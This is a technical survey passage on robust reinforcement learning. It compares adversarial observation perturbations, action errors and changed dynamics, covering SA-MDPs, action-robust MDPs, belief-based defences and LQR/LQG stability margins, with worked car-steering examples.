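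The transition set also depends on the policy, so a designer cannot build it once and then optimise against it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state example. An agent that picks its two actions at random ignores its observations, so ε(s) is zero everywhere and the corresponding uncertainty set contains only the nominal model. The best policy for that model earns 100 with correct observations but 0 against an adversary that can show any state in place of any other, because the policy relies on telling the states apart. The random policy earns 50 with or without the adversary.

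### Rewards that depend on the action

So far the reward has depended only on where the car goes. If it also depends on the action, the rewards must change along with the kernel. Suppose steering right carries a penalty of 1 because it brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Under the false reading, the car steers right 40% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.4 per step. A robust MDP with the original rewards would still base the penalty on the actions the policy requested, which gives 0.1 per step.

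The correct penalty also depends on the next state, because the next state is evidence about which action the car took. Under the false reading, the chance that the car steered right is 0.04/0.52, or about 8%, if it reaches the centre, and 0.36/0.48, or 75%, if it doesn't. The average penalty is therefore about 0.08 for the first transition and 0.75 for the second. Zhang and colleagues make this correction in their adversary MDP by averaging R(s,a,s') over the actions, with weights π(a|ŝ)P(s'|s,a).

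The same correction appears in bounds on the lost return. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, bound the damage from each kind of error using the "value function range" V̂, the gap between the values of the best and worst states under the nominal model. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bounds are:

| Error | Upper bound on the change in expected return |
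|---|---|
| transition probabilities, by at most ε in total variation | 2γ/(1−γ) · ε V̂ |
| action probabilities, by at most ε, through false observations | γ/(1−γ) · ε V̂ + 2/(1−γ) · ε |

The factor of 2 in the first row comes from a loose step in the proof and makes transition errors look worse. The averages of V under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between them times the range of V, so γ/(1−γ) is enough. The second term in the observation bound is a real difference and comes from the action-dependent part of the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, that term disappears, and the two bounds are identical once the factor of 2 is removed.

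Ying and colleagues conclude that reducing V̂ protects against both kinds of error. This makes sense because an error that sends the agent to the wrong state does little harm if all states are about equally good. However, a small V̂ does not guarantee good performance, because a policy that does equally badly in every state also has a small V̂.

### Why protection against false observations is not enough

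A policy that ignores its input is immune to every observation adversary, whatever the perturbation set, but it can still fail when the dynamics change. For example, a car that starts in the centre of its lane and never steers will stay there forever in still air, with a return of 100 at γ = 0.99, whatever its sensors report. If the lane ends 1 m from the centre and a steady crosswind pushes the car 0.2 m to the right per step, the car leaves the lane on the sixth step, with a return of about 4.9.

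The random policy in Zhang and colleagues' example has the same weakness. Its value is 50 because it makes a rewarded transition half the time, and a changed kernel that replaced those transitions with unrewarded ones would reduce the value to 0.

Even when a policy uses its observations, false observations cannot reproduce some changes in the dynamics. The transition kernel they induce is always a weighted average of the nominal effects of the available actions. In the two-action example, false observations can at worst make the car always steer right. The car then still has a 10% chance of reaching the centre, whereas a strong wind could reduce that chance to zero.

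Changed dynamics can also send the car to states that no action can reach under the nominal model. A real car has to turn before it can move sideways, so no steering command can shift it half a metre to the right within a fraction of a second while it still points straight ahead, but a gust or a patch of ice can. This difference does not appear with the simplified car in the earlier sections because steering moves that car directly sideways, which makes any gust within the steering range equivalent to a steering error.

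For the same reason, protection against wrong actions may not cover changed dynamics. Protection against false observations also does not always cover wrong actions, since an action adversary may choose an action that the policy would not take after any reading in B(s). Sun and colleagues warn that an agent trained against false observations can still fail when an attacker changes its actions.

### Action-robust MDPs

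Tessler and colleagues study action errors directly, whether a misreading or a motor fault caused them. In their "probabilistic" model, the action is suddenly replaced with probability α. In their "noisy" model, the action is always a blend, (1−α)a + αā.

The probabilistic model is a special case of a robust MDP. If the adversary would choose replacement actions from a distribution π̄(·|s), the kernel for every requested action a becomes

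(1−α) P(s'|s,a) + α Σ_b π̄(b|s) P(s'|s,b),

and the reward mixes in the same proportions. As nature's choice of π̄ varies, these kernels form a convex, rectangular uncertainty set. One detail needs care. The same replacement action determines both the next state and the reward, so nature must choose the two together. If it could combine the worst transition from one action with the worst reward from another, the guarantee would be too pessimistic.

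Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, write the corresponding Bellman equation for episodes of fixed length. With Q(s,a) for the expected future reward after executing action a in state s, it is

V(s) = (1−α) maxₐ Q(s,a) + α min_b Q(s,b).

The agent's choice and the adversary's choice appear in separate terms, so a deterministic policy is optimal. Liu and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for this problem. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs no more episodes than the best possible algorithm for an ordinary MDP.

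In the noisy model, randomising can help. Suppose a car must swerve around an obstacle, and its reward is how far it moves to either side. The car and the wind each choose a number between −1 and 1, and the actual movement is the average of the two. If the car always swerves fully to the right, the wind can cancel the swerve, and the reward is 0. If the car swerves fully left or fully right with equal probability, and the wind's choice cannot depend on the car's, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the wind does. In the probabilistic model with α = 0.5, always swerving fully right earns 0.5 without randomising.

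The noisy model can also be written as a robust MDP, but nature must choose one distribution of ā for each state, before the agent draws its action. The uncertainty set is therefore s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, which is why randomising can help the agent.

α may need to be larger than the total variation distance caused by the worst misreading. Liu and colleagues show that replacing actions with probability α changes the action distribution by at most α. However, some changes of size α require a higher replacement probability. In the running example, the false reading lowers the probability of steering left from 0.9 to 0.6, a distance of 0.3. An adversary that replaces the action with probability 0.3 can only lower it to 0.63, so α must be at least 1/3 to cover the misreading.

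The probabilistic model covers an observation adversary if π(a|ŝ) ≥ (1−α)π(a|s) for every action a and every ŝ in B(s). A deterministic policy that changes its action after a misreading needs α = 1, which gives the adversary full control. For such policies, a limit on the size of the action error is more useful. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* uses such a limit, which covers every misreading that changes the action by no more than that amount.

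A designer who uses the probabilistic model chooses only α and does not have to list the possible masses or friction coefficients. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this convenience also limits their approach, which cannot handle every kind of worst-case disturbance. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared the probabilistic method with its own, which targets changed dynamics, and found the probabilistic one "lacking in robustness".

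### One attacker, four places to interfere

McMahan and colleagues show that even when an attacker can corrupt several parts of the loop at once, the best attack on a fixed policy is the solution of a single MDP, which they call the meta-MDP. Each of their four subtimes becomes a separate move, and the attacker's state includes everything that has happened so far in the time step.

| The attacker knows | It may replace | What happens next |
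|---|---|---|
| s | the true state, with s† | the environment produces an observation of s† |
| s, o | the observation, with o† | the policy draws an action from π(· ∣ o†) |
| s, o, a | the action, with a† | the environment produces a reward |
| s, o, a, r | the reward, with r† | the environment moves to the next state |

After a replacement, the attacker's record contains the replaced value. The attacker receives its payoff only on the fourth move. If it wants to do as much harm as possible, that payoff is the negative of the agent's reward.

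Since one step of the environment takes four moves in the meta-MDP, the discount factor must be γ^(1/4). Four moves then discount the future by exactly γ. For γ = 0.99, the discount per move is about 0.9975. Using 0.99 per move would make the attacker far too short-sighted, because a payoff 100 environment steps away would count for about 0.02 instead of 0.37. (The payoff arrives three moves into each step, so all returns also shrink by a factor of γ^(3/4), but this does not affect which attack is best.)

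We rule out one kind of attack by letting the attacker replace the item it targets only with itself. Allowing only false observations recovers the problem that Zhang and colleagues solved. If there are finitely many possible rewards, the meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original problem, so standard methods find the best attack in polynomial time. The attacker can also learn the best attack by trial and error without knowing the model. The defender's problem is NP-hard in general when the attacker may falsify observations.

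The four moves also keep the transitions linear. The induced kernel multiplies the policy by the transition probabilities, so if both are linear in some set of features, their product is quadratic. In the meta-MDP, each transition stays linear because the policy and the environment act in separate moves, so methods for large linear problems still work.

McMahan and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava. The agent has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step it spends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The attacker can interfere in only two regions of the grid. Without an attack, the best policy scores 3.

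| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| false observations | −100 |
| changed actions | −160 |
| changed true state | 0 |

The attacker who changes actions does more harm than the one who falsifies observations, because it can force any move that a false observation could cause, as well as others. An attacker who moves the agent can put it into lava directly, but the agent then sees where it is and leaves immediately.

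Moving the agent is also a transition error. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) adds a bounded shift to the next state and treats the shift as one more unknown parameter of the dynamics. An attacker who moves the agent before it observes its position cannot make it walk into lava by mistake, so in this grid moving the agent does less harm than false observations. This does not contradict the inclusion, which applies only to uncertainty sets that contain the transition kernels whose effects false observations can reproduce.

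When McMahan and colleagues computed a defence, the new path passed between the two dangerous regions and still scored 3 under attack.

### A miscalibrated sensor as a different world

The translations so far work for one policy at a time. In one important case, an observation error is equivalent to the same changed MDP for every policy, so a designer can optimise against it directly.

Suppose a sensor always shows b(s) when the true state is s, where b is a fixed function that never gives two states the same reading. Each reading o then corresponds to exactly one true state, b⁻¹(o), and we can rewrite the whole problem in terms of readings:

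P_b(o'|o,a) = P(b⁻¹(o') | b⁻¹(o), a),

r_b(o,a,o') = r(b⁻¹(o), a, b⁻¹(o')).

An agent with the faulty sensor in the original world receives the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, as an agent with a perfect sensor in the rewritten one. Every policy, including any that uses memory, therefore has the same expected return in both worlds, so the same policies are optimal.

For example, suppose a wall is 1 m to the right of the lane's centre, and the position sensor reads 0.3 m too far to the left. The car touches the wall when the sensor reads 0.7 m. For any policy, this is the same as an accurate sensor and a wall 0.3 m closer to the centre. A policy that learned with a correct sensor that 0.9 m is safe will crash in either case. Zhang and colleagues illustrate false observations with a similar picture of a car that hits a wall because its GPS position is wrong.

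Away from the wall, the constant error does not affect the dynamics, so the car cannot detect it from its readings. The error changes only the rewards, because the car now reads −0.3 m at the centre of the lane. A robust MDP with uncertain transitions but fixed rewards therefore does not protect against a constant offset on an open road.

If the sensor instead has a scaling error that multiplies every offset by 1.1, then steering by a changes the reading by 1.1a. The car behaves as if its steering were 10% stronger and the lane 10% wider, and it can detect the apparent change in steering from its readings.

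If engineers know the constant offset b, they can correct the readings. If they know only that b is between −0.3 m and 0.3 m, they have a robust MDP with one transition kernel and one reward function for each possible offset. The offset is the same in every state, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. A rectangular approximation would let the wall be in a different place each time the car approached it.

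The equivalence fails when two true states can give the same reading. Suppose a faulty sensor shows only the distance from the centre, so that 0.3 m to the left and 0.3 m to the right both read 0.3 m. Steering 0.3 m left centres the car if it is on the right, but puts it 0.6 m from the centre if it is on the left. No inverse b⁻¹ exists, and the next reading depends on more than the current reading and action, so the readings no longer form an MDP. Memory also becomes useful, because the car can steer 0.1 m left and tell which side it is on by whether the reading falls to 0.2 m or rises to 0.4 m.

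In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, the adversary shows the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in either of the other two. The agent therefore cannot recover the true state by learning to reverse the labels.

Look-alike states do no harm if the same action is best in all of them. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* studies perturbation sets in which no false observation changes the optimal action. Under that condition, a policy that is optimal with correct observations can also be optimal against the worst adversary. The condition is hard to meet in every state. If the car can only steer left or right and its readings may be wrong by 0.2 m, the condition fails whenever the car is within 0.2 m of the centre, because a false reading can then place the car on the wrong side.

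### Which guarantee covers which error

Except for the last row, these implications apply to a single fixed policy. They also require that any reward for an action depends on the action the environment actually receives.

| A guarantee against | also covers | if |
|---|---|---|
| wrong actions | false observations | for every ŝ in B(s), the guarantee allows the action distribution π(· ∣ ŝ) |
| replaced actions, with probability α | false observations | π(a ∣ ŝ) ≥ (1−α)π(a ∣ s) for every action a and every ŝ in B(s) |
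| changed transitions | wrong actions or false observations | the uncertainty set contains kernels that imitate all of those errors |
| false observations | wrong actions | every action distribution the action adversary can produce equals π(· ∣ ŝ) for some ŝ in B(s) |
| wrong actions | changed transitions | each changed kernel, averaged over the policy's actions, equals the nominal result of some allowed wrong action distribution |
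| false observations | changed transitions | each changed kernel, averaged over the policy's actions, equals the induced kernel of some allowed observation adversary |
| changed transitions and rewards | a fixed sensor error | no two states give the same reading, and the set contains the MDP rewritten in terms of readings |

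## Why planning against corrupted observations is harder than planning against uncertain transitions

An observation adversary acts through the policy, so its options change whenever a designer changes the policy. The standard algorithms for robust MDPs assume that the adversary's options stay the same, so they cannot find the best policy against an observation adversary.

### Testing a policy and choosing one

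For a fixed policy π, the worst case is easy to compute. Zhang and colleagues proved that the policy's value against the strongest observation adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)].

This is a robust Bellman equation in which the minimum is over false readings instead of transition kernels. Its right-hand side defines a contraction, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in robust value iteration.

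To find the best policy, we need to add a maximum over π. In a rectangular robust MDP this works because the agent sees s, so π(·|s) appears only in the equation for s, and we can optimize each state separately. With false observations, π(·|ŝ) appears in the equation of every state that the adversary can make look like ŝ. If the car's readings may be wrong by 0.2 m, the correction it chooses for a reading of 0.3 m may be applied at any true offset from 0.1 m to 0.5 m. The best correction for one of these offsets may be poor for another.

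Adding the agent's choice can also destroy the contraction. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies an update in which the agent takes the action that looks best at the false reading, and the adversary picks the reading whose action is worst in the true state. Suppose that in the true state, steering left is worth 100 and steering right is worth 0. At a nearby false reading, the current estimates are 10.01 for left and 10.00 for right, so the agent steers left whether it gets the true reading or the false one. If the estimate of 10.01 falls by 0.02, the false reading makes the agent steer right, and the worst case drops from 100 to 0. Because a change of 0.02 in the estimates can change the result by 100, repeated sweeps need not converge.

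A common training method avoids this update by alternating between two easier problems, learning the worst adversary for the current policy and improving the policy against that adversary. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that this doubles the number of trials in the environment. Their method instead derives the adversary from the agent's value estimates, which is possible because, for a fixed policy, the adversary's value is the agent's worst-case value with the sign reversed.

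### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has three states, A, B and C. In each state the agent can stay or move, and moving takes it from A to B, B to C, or C back to A. The agent earns 1 for moving out of A or staying in B or C, and 0 otherwise. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

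With correct observations, the best policy moves in A and stays in B and C, for a return of 100 from every state. This policy and four others guarantee the following returns against the worst adversary.

| Policy | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| move at reading A, stay at B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
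| stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Any deterministic policy that reacts to the reading earns nothing, because the adversary can always show a reading that triggers the wrong action. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move", and from A both do worse than tossing a coin. So an SA-MDP may require a randomised policy. In an ordinary MDP, or a robust MDP with an sa-rectangular set, some deterministic policy always does at least as well in every state as any randomised one.

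Even with randomisation, no memoryless policy is best from every state. Such a policy would have to guarantee 100 from B and C, since "always stay" does. To do so, it would have to stay after every reading the adversary can show in those two states, which includes all three readings. But then it would also stay in A and earn 0 there, while the coin toss earns 50.

Varying the action probabilities with the reading gives this adversary more options without helping the agent, so the best memoryless policies use the same probabilities for all three readings. The probability of staying that gives the highest guarantee is about 0.9 if the agent starts in A and 1 if it starts in B or C.

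Now suppose the agent sees the true state, but an action adversary may replace its action with probability up to 0.1. Moving in A and staying in B and C still earns at least 0.9 per step on average in every state, so this policy guarantees 90 from all three. No other policy guarantees more from any of them.

### How much a small change in the action distribution can cost

Even without an optimal policy, a designer can try to limit the damage, but the value-loss bound of Zhang and colleagues is little help. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when the total variation distance is below about 0.005, as calculated earlier.

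Part of this weakness comes from the proof, which relies on a general inequality for comparing two policies. A direct argument does better. If the distance is at most ε, we can couple the disturbed and undisturbed agents so that, while they are in the same state, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. Their rewards are identical until they first choose differently, and after that the rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The loss is therefore at most

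1/(1−γ) − (1−ε)/(1−γ(1−ε)).

| Distance ε | Loss allowed by the earlier bound | Loss allowed by the coupling argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.005 | 99.0 | 33.4 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 50.3 |
| 0.3 | 5,941 | 97.7 |

The bound on lost return in the last column cannot be improved without knowing more about the task. An agent that earns 1 per step until its first wrong action, and nothing afterwards, loses exactly this amount if false readings cause a wrong action with probability ε at each step. False readings that change one action in a hundred can therefore halve the return when the agent cannot recover from a mistake, as with a car that leaves its lane.

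### The cost of computing a defence

Suppose we fix the adversary instead of the policy. In a robust MDP, fixing nature's kernel leaves an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal memoryless policy. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that fixing an observation adversary leaves a partially observable MDP (POMDP), because each true state produces each reading with a fixed probability. The current reading may fit several true states, and earlier readings and actions can help the agent tell them apart.

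The defender's problem is hard even against one known attack, because the agent already has to solve a POMDP, and finding a near-optimal memoryless policy for a POMDP is NP-hard. McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses the best reply. They use the POMDP result to prove that finding an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, even if both sides must use memoryless policies.

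The problem becomes tractable if the attacker can change the true state, the action or the reward but not the observation. McMahan and colleagues show how to compute an optimal memoryless defence in polynomial time against an attacker who wants to minimise the return, provided that the agent fully observes the environment and there are finitely many possible rewards. They also handle attackers with other goals when episodes have a fixed length.

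The method works backwards from the last step. If an attacker can alter the car's steering, the planner finds the most harmful correction the attacker could substitute for each true offset and each correction the car could request. It then chooses the request with the best worst case and repeats the calculation one step earlier. Randomising doesn't help the car, because the attacker sees the requested action before replacing it. The same is true in an sa-rectangular robust MDP, where nature chooses the transition probabilities after seeing the action.

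Planning against corrupted observations is harder than solving a *rectangular* robust MDP, where the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. Robust MDPs are also NP-hard when the uncertainty set links the transition probabilities of different states, as when one unknown friction coefficient applies to the whole road. A designer who needs a realistic, non-rectangular model of the dynamics may therefore face a problem just as hard. False observations link the agent's own choices in different states, rather than the transition probabilities.

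### What memory buys

If the agent in the three-state example knows that it starts in A, memory lets it move once and then stay forever, which earns 100 whatever observations the adversary shows it. The best memoryless policy guarantees only 60.7. But if the agent starts in C, the same plan moves it to A and keeps it there, where it earns nothing.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether some policy with memory could be best from every state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) used the same example to prove that none can. To get any reward from A when the readings are correct, a policy must eventually move after a run of readings that all show A. An adversary can produce the same run while the agent is in C. The agent then leaves C and loses a reward, so its total is less than the 100 it could have had by staying.

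Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore look for the best policy for a given distribution of starting states, which always exists if the agent may use memory. If A, B and C are equally likely, the best guarantee in the example is 66.7. The adversary can show A at every step, so the readings carry no information. Moving also leaves all three states equally likely, so the agent can do no better than staying, which is rewarded in two of the three states.

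The model assumes that the agent doesn't see its rewards while it acts. If it did, a single reward of 0 after staying would reveal that it was in A.

Memory also helps in a more realistic test on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Kaplowitz and colleagues first found that, over the 12 decisions they considered, one fixed sequence of actions was optimal whatever the screen showed, so false observations could not do harm. They then made the game start at random from one of two similar screens that the adversary could make the agent mistake for each other. The value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when the agent and the adversary both had memory, and about 0.759 when neither did.

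However, an adversary with memory can be more dangerous. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues designed, giving both sides memory reduces the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. The agent could ignore its own memory, so the loss comes from the adversary's memory, which lets the adversary choose its false reading based on the agent's first action.

Computing these policies takes much longer as steps are added because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With three possible readings per step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten readings. On randomly generated games, the solver took about 1.5 seconds for six steps, 52 seconds for eight, and 2,200 seconds for ten.

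Neural networks with memory can approximate a solution with less computation, but without guarantees. In the grid world where false readings repeatedly sent an agent into a trap, Zhang and colleagues found a policy with eight memory states that earned nearly the full reward. But they tested it against the adversary that had beaten the original policy, and an adversary designed for the new policy might reduce its reward further.

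They also trained networks with and without memory on four simulated robots, alternating between training the agent and training the adversary, and tested each network against many attacks. Memory raised the score under the worst attack on all four robots, for example from 976 to 1,224 on Hopper and from 33 to 716 on the four-legged Ant. The gain on HalfCheetah, from 2,170 to 2,485, was small compared with the variation between episodes. Without an adversary in training, memory lowered HalfCheetah's score from −660 to −886, so a network does not automatically learn to use its memory for defence.

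### Tracking the possible true states

A belief-based defence uses memory more explicitly, by keeping a set of the true states that fit the history. Suppose the car reads 0.3 m and its readings may be wrong by up to 0.2 m, so its true offset is between 0.1 m and 0.5 m. It steers 0.3 m left, which should put it between −0.2 m and 0.2 m. If the next reading is again 0.3 m, that reading alone would allow any offset from 0.1 m to 0.5 m. Only offsets from 0.1 m to 0.2 m also fit the range expected after steering, so memory reduces the width of the possible range from 0.4 m to 0.1 m.

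The method in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng) finds each action's worst value over this set and takes the action whose worst value is highest. Its learning update isn't a contraction in general either. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested where the first method's robustness comes from. In one experiment, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 square in steps of 0.5, aiming for a goal and avoiding two bombs, while each coordinate of its position reading may be wrong by 0.25. These are the average returns over ten training runs.

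| Rule for choosing actions | No attack | Attack that searches for harmful readings |
|---|---|---|
| best action for the reading | 4.1 | −20.8 |
| best worst case, using the latest reading only | −0.6 | −26.0 |
| best worst case, using the belief set | 3.7 | 2.0 |

An agent that acted cautiously without memory did worse than one with no defence, because the set of possible positions around a single reading was too large to act on. The same kind of caution helped when the agent used a belief set.

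The belief set can still be too large. On a coarser version of the task, a 5 × 5 grid where each reading could be off by a whole cell, the belief-based agent averaged −687 even without an attacker, against 7.35 for ordinary Q-learning. The set still held between three and four cells on average, and with a bomb often among the dangers, about 70% of episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. When Venkatesh and colleagues had the same trained agent act as if its readings were correct, its median return without an attack was 7.09. Under the worst of the attacks they tried, the agent averaged −744 with the cautious rule and −976 when it took its readings as correct. Caution while acting therefore provided most of the protection, but it also caused the loss when there was no attack.

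A belief set can exclude the true state if the dynamics used to compute it are wrong. In the car example, suppose the true offset is 0.4 m at the first reading. Steering 0.3 m left should take the car to 0.1 m, but an unexpected gust leaves it at 0.3 m. The sensor now correctly reads 0.3 m, but the belief set runs only from 0.1 m to 0.2 m and so excludes the car's actual position. To allow for gusts that shift it by up to 0.2 m, the car must widen its prediction to between −0.4 m and 0.4 m. The second reading then narrows the offset only to between 0.1 m and 0.4 m, so most of the precision gained from memory is lost. The experiments by Venkatesh and colleagues avoid this problem because their belief sets use the true dynamics.

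### When the ordinary optimal policy is also robust

Li and colleagues argue that examples like the three-state one are rare in practice. Their consistency assumption is that no reading in B(s) changes the optimal action. They prove that, under this assumption, the optimal policy for correct observations is also optimal under attack in every state. This policy is deterministic and needs no memory. The three-state example violates the assumption because the adversary can make A, where the agent should move, look like B, where it should stay.

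They also prove that the assumption can fail only within ε of a state where two actions tie for best, or where the optimal values jump. They estimate the volume of these exceptional states as roughly εᵈ in a d-dimensional state space, which seems too low. If the values vary continuously and two actions are each best in some region, the actions tie along the whole boundary between the regions, and the volume near a boundary shrinks only in proportion to ε. In the earlier example of a car that can steer only left or right, the boundary is the centre of the lane. If the lane extends 1 m to each side, a fifth of all positions lie within 0.2 m of the centre, and a good policy keeps the car there most of the time.

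Such exceptions often do little harm, since near a tie both actions are almost equally good. They matter when a small mistake has serious consequences. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog the traveller may step towards the wrong edge, so the wide bridge may be the better choice. The optimal policy for correct observations is therefore not robust in this example, and making it robust requires planning a different route.

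If the optimal policy is robust in most tasks, trained agents must fail so easily for another reason, which Li and colleagues attribute to the way training measures error. For example, an agent's value estimates might be correct everywhere in the 2 m lane except in ten evenly spaced strips, each 1 mm wide. The agent errs in only 0.5% of positions, so its average error is small and it drives well. But every position is within 0.2 m of a strip, so an adversary can always find a reading that causes a mistake. Li and colleagues therefore train their agent to reduce an approximation of the largest error instead of the average one.

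*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) later defined a version of the SA-MDP in which the adversary must satisfy the consistency assumption. In this version, ordinary training and training against the worst adversary therefore have the same ideal solution.

In practice they produce very different policies. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, from December 2025, compared the two on simulated robots:

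| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: worst attack | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

The paper attributes the gap to both methods improving a policy in small steps and stopping when no small step helps. The strongest adversary creates many extra stopping points, where the policy is robust but gets little reward. The paper's proposed method, BARPO, varies the adversary's strength during training and gives better results than adversarial training alone, so at least part of the gap is a failure of training. Some of it may still be a real trade-off, because nobody knows the optimal actions for these robots well enough to check whether the consistency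 assumption holds.

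## Linear control: a case where both errors can be computed exactly

In linear control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, engineers can calculate the optimal policy exactly if the cost is quadratic. They can also calculate exactly how much each kind of error worsens the policy's performance.

### One gain, two kinds of noise

Suppose the car's offset follows x' = x + u + w, where u is the steering correction and w is a random push from the wind. The sensor reads x + e, where e is a random error, and the policy steers back by a fraction k of the reading, so u = −k(x + e). Substituting gives

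x' = (1−k)x − ke + w.

If the pushes and sensor errors are independent with mean zero and variances σw² and σe², the variance V of the offset settles where V = (1−k)²V + k²σe² + σw². Solving for V gives

V = (k²σe² + σw²)/(2k − k²), for k between 0 and 2.

The factor k² applies only to the sensor noise, which acts through the policy. With σw² = 1, the best gain is 1 if the sensor is perfect and about 0.27 if σe² = 10.

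| Gain | Variance with a perfect sensor | Variance with σe² = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 11 |
| k = 0.27 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Each tuning performs badly in the conditions the other was chosen for. A designer who knows only that σe² lies between 0 and 10, and who plans for the worst case, would choose 0.27. The variance would then be twice what is necessary whenever the sensor was perfect.

Replacing the fixed gain with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading against a prediction from the model, makes no difference here once the filter has settled. The settled filter gives each new reading a weight of 0.27. The car steers back by its whole estimated offset, so the prediction for the next step is always zero, and the next estimate is 0.27 times the next reading. This is the same policy as before, with the same variance of 3.7.

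The filter starts to help when the designer also wants to keep the corrections small. Minimising the variance of the offset plus the variance of the correction gives a total of 4.44 with the best fixed gain and 4.32 with the filter. The filter helps much more when the sensor measures only part of the state, such as position without velocity.

The dynamics are also wrong if the steering is stronger or weaker than expected. If it delivers m times the requested correction, the car is stable only if mk is between 0 and 2. With k = 1, the car becomes unstable when the steering is twice as strong as expected, whereas with k = 0.27 it stays stable until the steering is 7.4 times as strong. The lower gain is therefore worse against wind but tolerates a larger error in the steering gain. Both are dynamics errors, but wind enters the loop from outside, while a wrong steering gain changes how the loop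 responds to every input.

### Guaranteed margins when the state is visible

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) extends this kind of calculation to systems with many state variables. It assumes that the controller receives the exact state x, and minimises the total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over time, where the matrices Q and R set the penalties on deviations of x from zero and on control effort. The best policy multiplies the state by a fixed gain matrix, u = −Kx.

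LQR controllers that act continuously in time tolerate large errors in the strength of the actuator. The proof is short for a system with one state variable, ẋ = ax + bu, and cost qx² + ru². The best gain is K = bS/r, where S is the positive solution of the Riccati equation

2aS − b²S²/r + q = 0.

Dividing by 2S and rearranging gives a = bK/2 − q/(2S). If the actuator delivers m times the requested action, the state follows ẋ = (a − mbK)x, and

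a − mbK = (½ − m)bK − q/(2S).

The right-hand side is negative whenever m ≥ ½, so the system stays stable if the actuator loses up to half its strength or becomes stronger by any factor.

In *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, Molander and Willems trace these limits to an inequality that Kalman proved. The inequality also guarantees a phase margin of 60°, so the loop tolerates an extra delay of up to a sixth of a cycle at the frequency where its gain is 1. According to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), the guarantee holds whenever Q and R have only positive eigenvalues and the cost has no cross-terms between state and control. A controller that acts in discrete steps has weaker guarantees. For example, the limit for the car with k = 1 is m < 2.

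### Doyle's counterexample

Real controllers can rarely measure the whole state. The standard solution is to run a Kalman filter on the noisy measurements and apply the LQR gain to its estimate. This combination, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, is optimal if the model is correct and the noise is Gaussian. In 1978, John Doyle showed that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margins.

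His example has two state variables and a sensor that measures only the first:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w,

ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w,

y = x₁ + v.

The process noise w has intensity σ, the sensor noise v has intensity 1, and the designer assumes that the actuator gain m is 1. For a cost of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², the best controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the filter's estimates and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the difference between the reading and its prediction. The system can be stable only if

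d + f − 4 + 2(m−1)df > 0 and 1 + (1−m)df > 0.

Taking q = σ = 9,600 gives d = f = 100, and the system is then stable only if m lies between about 0.9902 and 1.0001. An actuator 0.02% stronger than specified makes the system unstable. If the controller measured both variables exactly, the same f would keep the system stable for every m above 0.02.

In both conditions, the error m − 1 is multiplied by df, which is 10,000 here. The filter predicts the effect of each command using m = 1, so any error in the actuator gain corrupts its estimate. The controller then multiplies the corrupted estimate by f to produce the next command. Increasing q and σ makes the tolerance arbitrarily small. The weakness comes from having to infer x₂ through a model that may be wrong, not from large observation errors, since the sensor in this example is very accurate compared with the process noise.

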